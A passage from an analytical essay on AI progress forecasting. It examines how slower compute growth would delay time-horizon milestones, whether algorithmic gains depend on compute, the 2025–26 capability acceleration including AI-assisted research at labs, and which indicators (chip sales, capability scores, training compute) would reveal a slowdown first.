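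The more demanding milestone is delayed longer because more of the progress toward it happens after the slowdown begins. Suppose the horizon doubles every six months for three years and every 18 months after that. A milestone eight doublings away arrives after six years instead of four, but one twelve doublings away arrives after twelve years instead of six.

### What the experiments tested

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether s is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family use essentially the same algorithms, so differences between them should mainly reflect compute. They estimated most time horizons from benchmark scores. They measured the Llama models' horizons directly, but less carefully than METR normally does. Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute, one value of s explained 91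 percent of the variation within each group. Ten times more compute made the horizon about 2.8 times longer.

The gains flattened somewhat for the largest models. This may be partly because every Llama model was trained on the same amount of data, which is too little to make full use of the largest one. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95 percent, but some flattening remained. Allowing for such diminishing returns increased the forecast delay in reaching 50 percent success on one-week tasks from two years to seven.

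These experiments test only the first equation. They hold algorithms fixed, so they can't show whether algorithms would improve more slowly with less compute. The historical trends can't show it either. They would have looked about the same until now if, regardless of compute, algorithms had improved 3.5-fold a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues infer from their data. But the trends would then respond very differently to a slowdown.

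| Growth of research compute (factor a year) | Horizon doubling time if algorithms depend on compute (months) | Same, if algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year regardless (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 14 | 9 |
| 1 (no growth) | Progress eventually stops | 15 |

The seven-year delay therefore depends mostly on an assumption about algorithms that the data do not test.

### Do better algorithms need more compute?

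Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate it as the improvement in capability that compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that this makes it a residual, like TFP. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites studies in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 60 each year. Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate is a factor of 3.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 37.

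The best evidence that algorithms depend on compute comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with individual innovations removed and found that the innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10.

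Most of the rest came from changes that help more as models grow. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. An extrapolation to 2023 could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that the gains independent of scale amount to only about 9 percent a year.

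If this is right, much of what looks like algorithmic progress is a delayed benefit of scaling. That progress would shrink if compute stopped growing, even if researchers kept finding ideas at the same rate. But Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for frontier models rely on a long extrapolation. They also studied pre-training, while much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

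*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that most progress at the frontier came from compute. In its data, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so a developer with little new compute could still gain a lot by adopting the most efficient methods.

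AI systems might instead do the research themselves, improving software without additional compute. Whitfill and colleagues' main model excludes this possibility because compute is its only input to algorithmic progress. In an appendix, they add human researchers as a second input, with a weight of 0.67 against 0.33 for compute. In that version, halving the growth of compute lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50, because the number of researchers keeps rising.

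The same equation gives a rough test of whether self-improving software could sustain its own progress. Suppose AI does all the research, and 1 percent better algorithms provide 1 percent more effective research labor. That extra labor eventually improves algorithms by a further 0.95 × 0.67, or 0.64 percent. Because each round of improvement is smaller than the last, progress on fixed compute still fades. Progress could sustain itself only if 1 percent better algorithms raised effective labor by at least about 1.6 percent. That is possible, since better algorithms can both run more AI researchers on the same compute and make each one more capable. The threshold is also uncertain, because the weights in the equation are rough estimates for a single company.

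### When capability and compute part ways

AI capability began improving faster in 2024 without a matching rise in compute growth. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work step by step before answering, came out. The best score among non-reasoning models rose 6 points a year. Training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, and growth in chip sales had slowed since 2023. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, 12 points more than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI probably used less compute to train it.

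This acceleration is a problem for any model in which capability growth is strictly proportional to compute growth. A forecaster could defend proportionality by treating reasoning as a rare event, or by noting that developers were spending much more on reinforcement learning and on running models for longer. In either case, training compute alone would not have predicted the acceleration.

The evidence for the acceleration is fairly strong in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and tested how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks that give a model five attempts and no outside tools, showed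 no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

Progress in Anthropic's models may have sped up again. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the models' scores have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

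The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) adds that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

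Ruling out training compute also doesn't rule out compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to give them more compute. Allowing for this increase reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. It is an assumption that Anthropic would have increased compute in this way, but the assumption is reasonable and brings the episode closer to Whitfill and colleagues' model.

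In October 2026, Google DeepMind also credited more compute and organizational investment for the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model, and reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in an interview that The News International published in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

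### Have the forecasts held up in 2026?

ECI scores show no slowdown. From September 2024 to June 2026, every new record was within about 2 points of a straight line rising 14 points a year. Extending that line to November 2026 gives 168. *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, about five months ahead of the trend. Part of the gap may come from changes in the index, since the reported score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 in September to 169 in November.

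Time horizons have also grown faster than the old trend. In a January update, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes in August 2025. At the old rate, the best model of February 2026 should have reached about 7 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate is above the old trend, but the interval includes the 7 hours that trend predicted.

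METR's choice of tasks also affects the trend. Its new set of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR later corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but changed older models' horizons less, as METR (2026) explained in March. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the tests had too few tasks that the best models couldn't do.

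Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor isn't equally hard at every length either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Even if AI improves at a constant rate, the horizon should therefore grow quickly through that range and more slowly afterward, which could be mistaken for a slowdown. Instead, growth sped up. The best horizon took 21 months to rise from 4 minutes to 40, then 11 months to rise from 40 minutes to more than 5 hours. This strengthens the case that the acceleration was real.

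AI has a much shorter horizon on real work than METR's tests suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, agents completed 46 percent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that the real-world horizon at least doubled in seven months. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at 80 percent reliability, OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly than prominent forecasts predicted. Both findings can be true because those forecasts assumed much faster growth than a doubling every seven months.

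Tasks that require judgment are harder still. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, among other tasks. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). A slowdown outside mathematics and programming could go unnoticed in the best-known capability measures.

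None of the 2026 results test the seven-year delay. OpenAI's compute projection stays close to the old trend until about 2028, so the forecasts with and without a slowdown are nearly the same until then.

### How soon capability scores would show a slowdown

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), which explains the method behind the ECI, provides the numbers needed to estimate the effect of halving growth in training compute from 5 to 2.5 times a year. Its scale fits capability to the logarithm of training compute with a slope of 0.168, so fivefold growth adds 0.27 units of capability a year. Algorithms add about 0.30. The sum is close to the observed increase of 0.55 units a year.

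If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the slowdown reduces ECI growth from 14 to about 11 points a year. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, it falls to about 8 points a year. The slope is uncertain because it comes from only three families of Llama models, whose separate estimates range from 0.12 to 0.20.

The detection formula for training compute also works for the ECI. Since September 2024, records have appeared about seven times a year and typically differed from the trend by 1.2 points. If that continues, a fall in ECI growth to 11 points a year would take about 10 months to detect if the old trend and the date of the change are known, and 21 months if both have to be estimated. A fall to 8 points a year would take 6 to 10 months. These times are probably underestimates, because slower progress would produce fewer records.

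Ho and colleagues tested a quicker method on simulated data. It detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months, but also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations with no change. On real data, it showed that progress had sped up 1.95-fold in April 2024, just short of the twofold threshold they had set for an acceleration. They published this result about 20 months later, partly because the index was new.

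The same data can therefore give either a fast, unreliable warning or a slower, more reliable one. Capability scores also can't show what caused a slowdown, and a fall in compute growth wouldn't appear in them if algorithms improved enough to make up for it.

### Which warning would come first?

Suppose the growth of newly installed AI computing power halves because companies raise their budgets more slowly. The lags below count from that change and combine the detection times with the roughly ten months that new chips take to affect released models.

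| Data | Likely lag | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data center construction | Up to two years early | Large sites take about 2.1 years to build |
| Chip sales | About a year | Quarterly figures with fairly small errors |
| Capability scores | 1.5 to 2.5 years | Nearly every major model gets a score, but algorithms affect it too |
| Training compute | 2.5 to 4 years, or longer | Developers rarely disclose it and can shift chips from other uses |
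| Transistor density | Probably never | Budgets can slow while chips keep improving |
| TFP | Decades, if ever | AI's effect is small compared with the noise |

Estimates of chip sales arrive quickly. For example, Epoch AI published its estimate of Broadcom's third-quarter shipments on November 4, about five weeks after the quarter ended. However, new chip generations can distort these estimates.

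The change would probably show up in capability scores before it showed up in estimates of training compute, although training compute is closer to the cause. The scores are public, and their scatter is small compared with a year's progress. Developers could also take chips from experiments to keep their largest training runs on trend. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that algorithmic progress depends on compute, later models would then improve more slowly while the training-compute data still looked normal.

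If chips slow first, however, a severe slowdown in transistor density could be visible after one missed or disappointing node (about three years), before it had much effect on AI. A modest slowdown would take six to nine years to confirm. Price-performance and chip sales might show the effect sooner, but rising budgets and better chip designs could hide it.

In the OpenAI scenario, compute growth slows around 2028. Construction data could warn forecasters before then, and chip sales could confirm the slowdown in about 2029. The simple trend predicts that AI will complete one-month tasks with 50 percent success in about 2029, but the slowdown moves that date to 2033. Forecasters who relied on capability scores would probably recognize the slowdown in 2029 or 2030, around the time AI missed the original date but several years before the revised one.

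Developers would notice a slowdown first because they can see their own budgets and unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the acceleration at Anthropic was clearer in internal models than in public ones. A slowdown could likewise stay hidden from outsiders until a company's next few releases.
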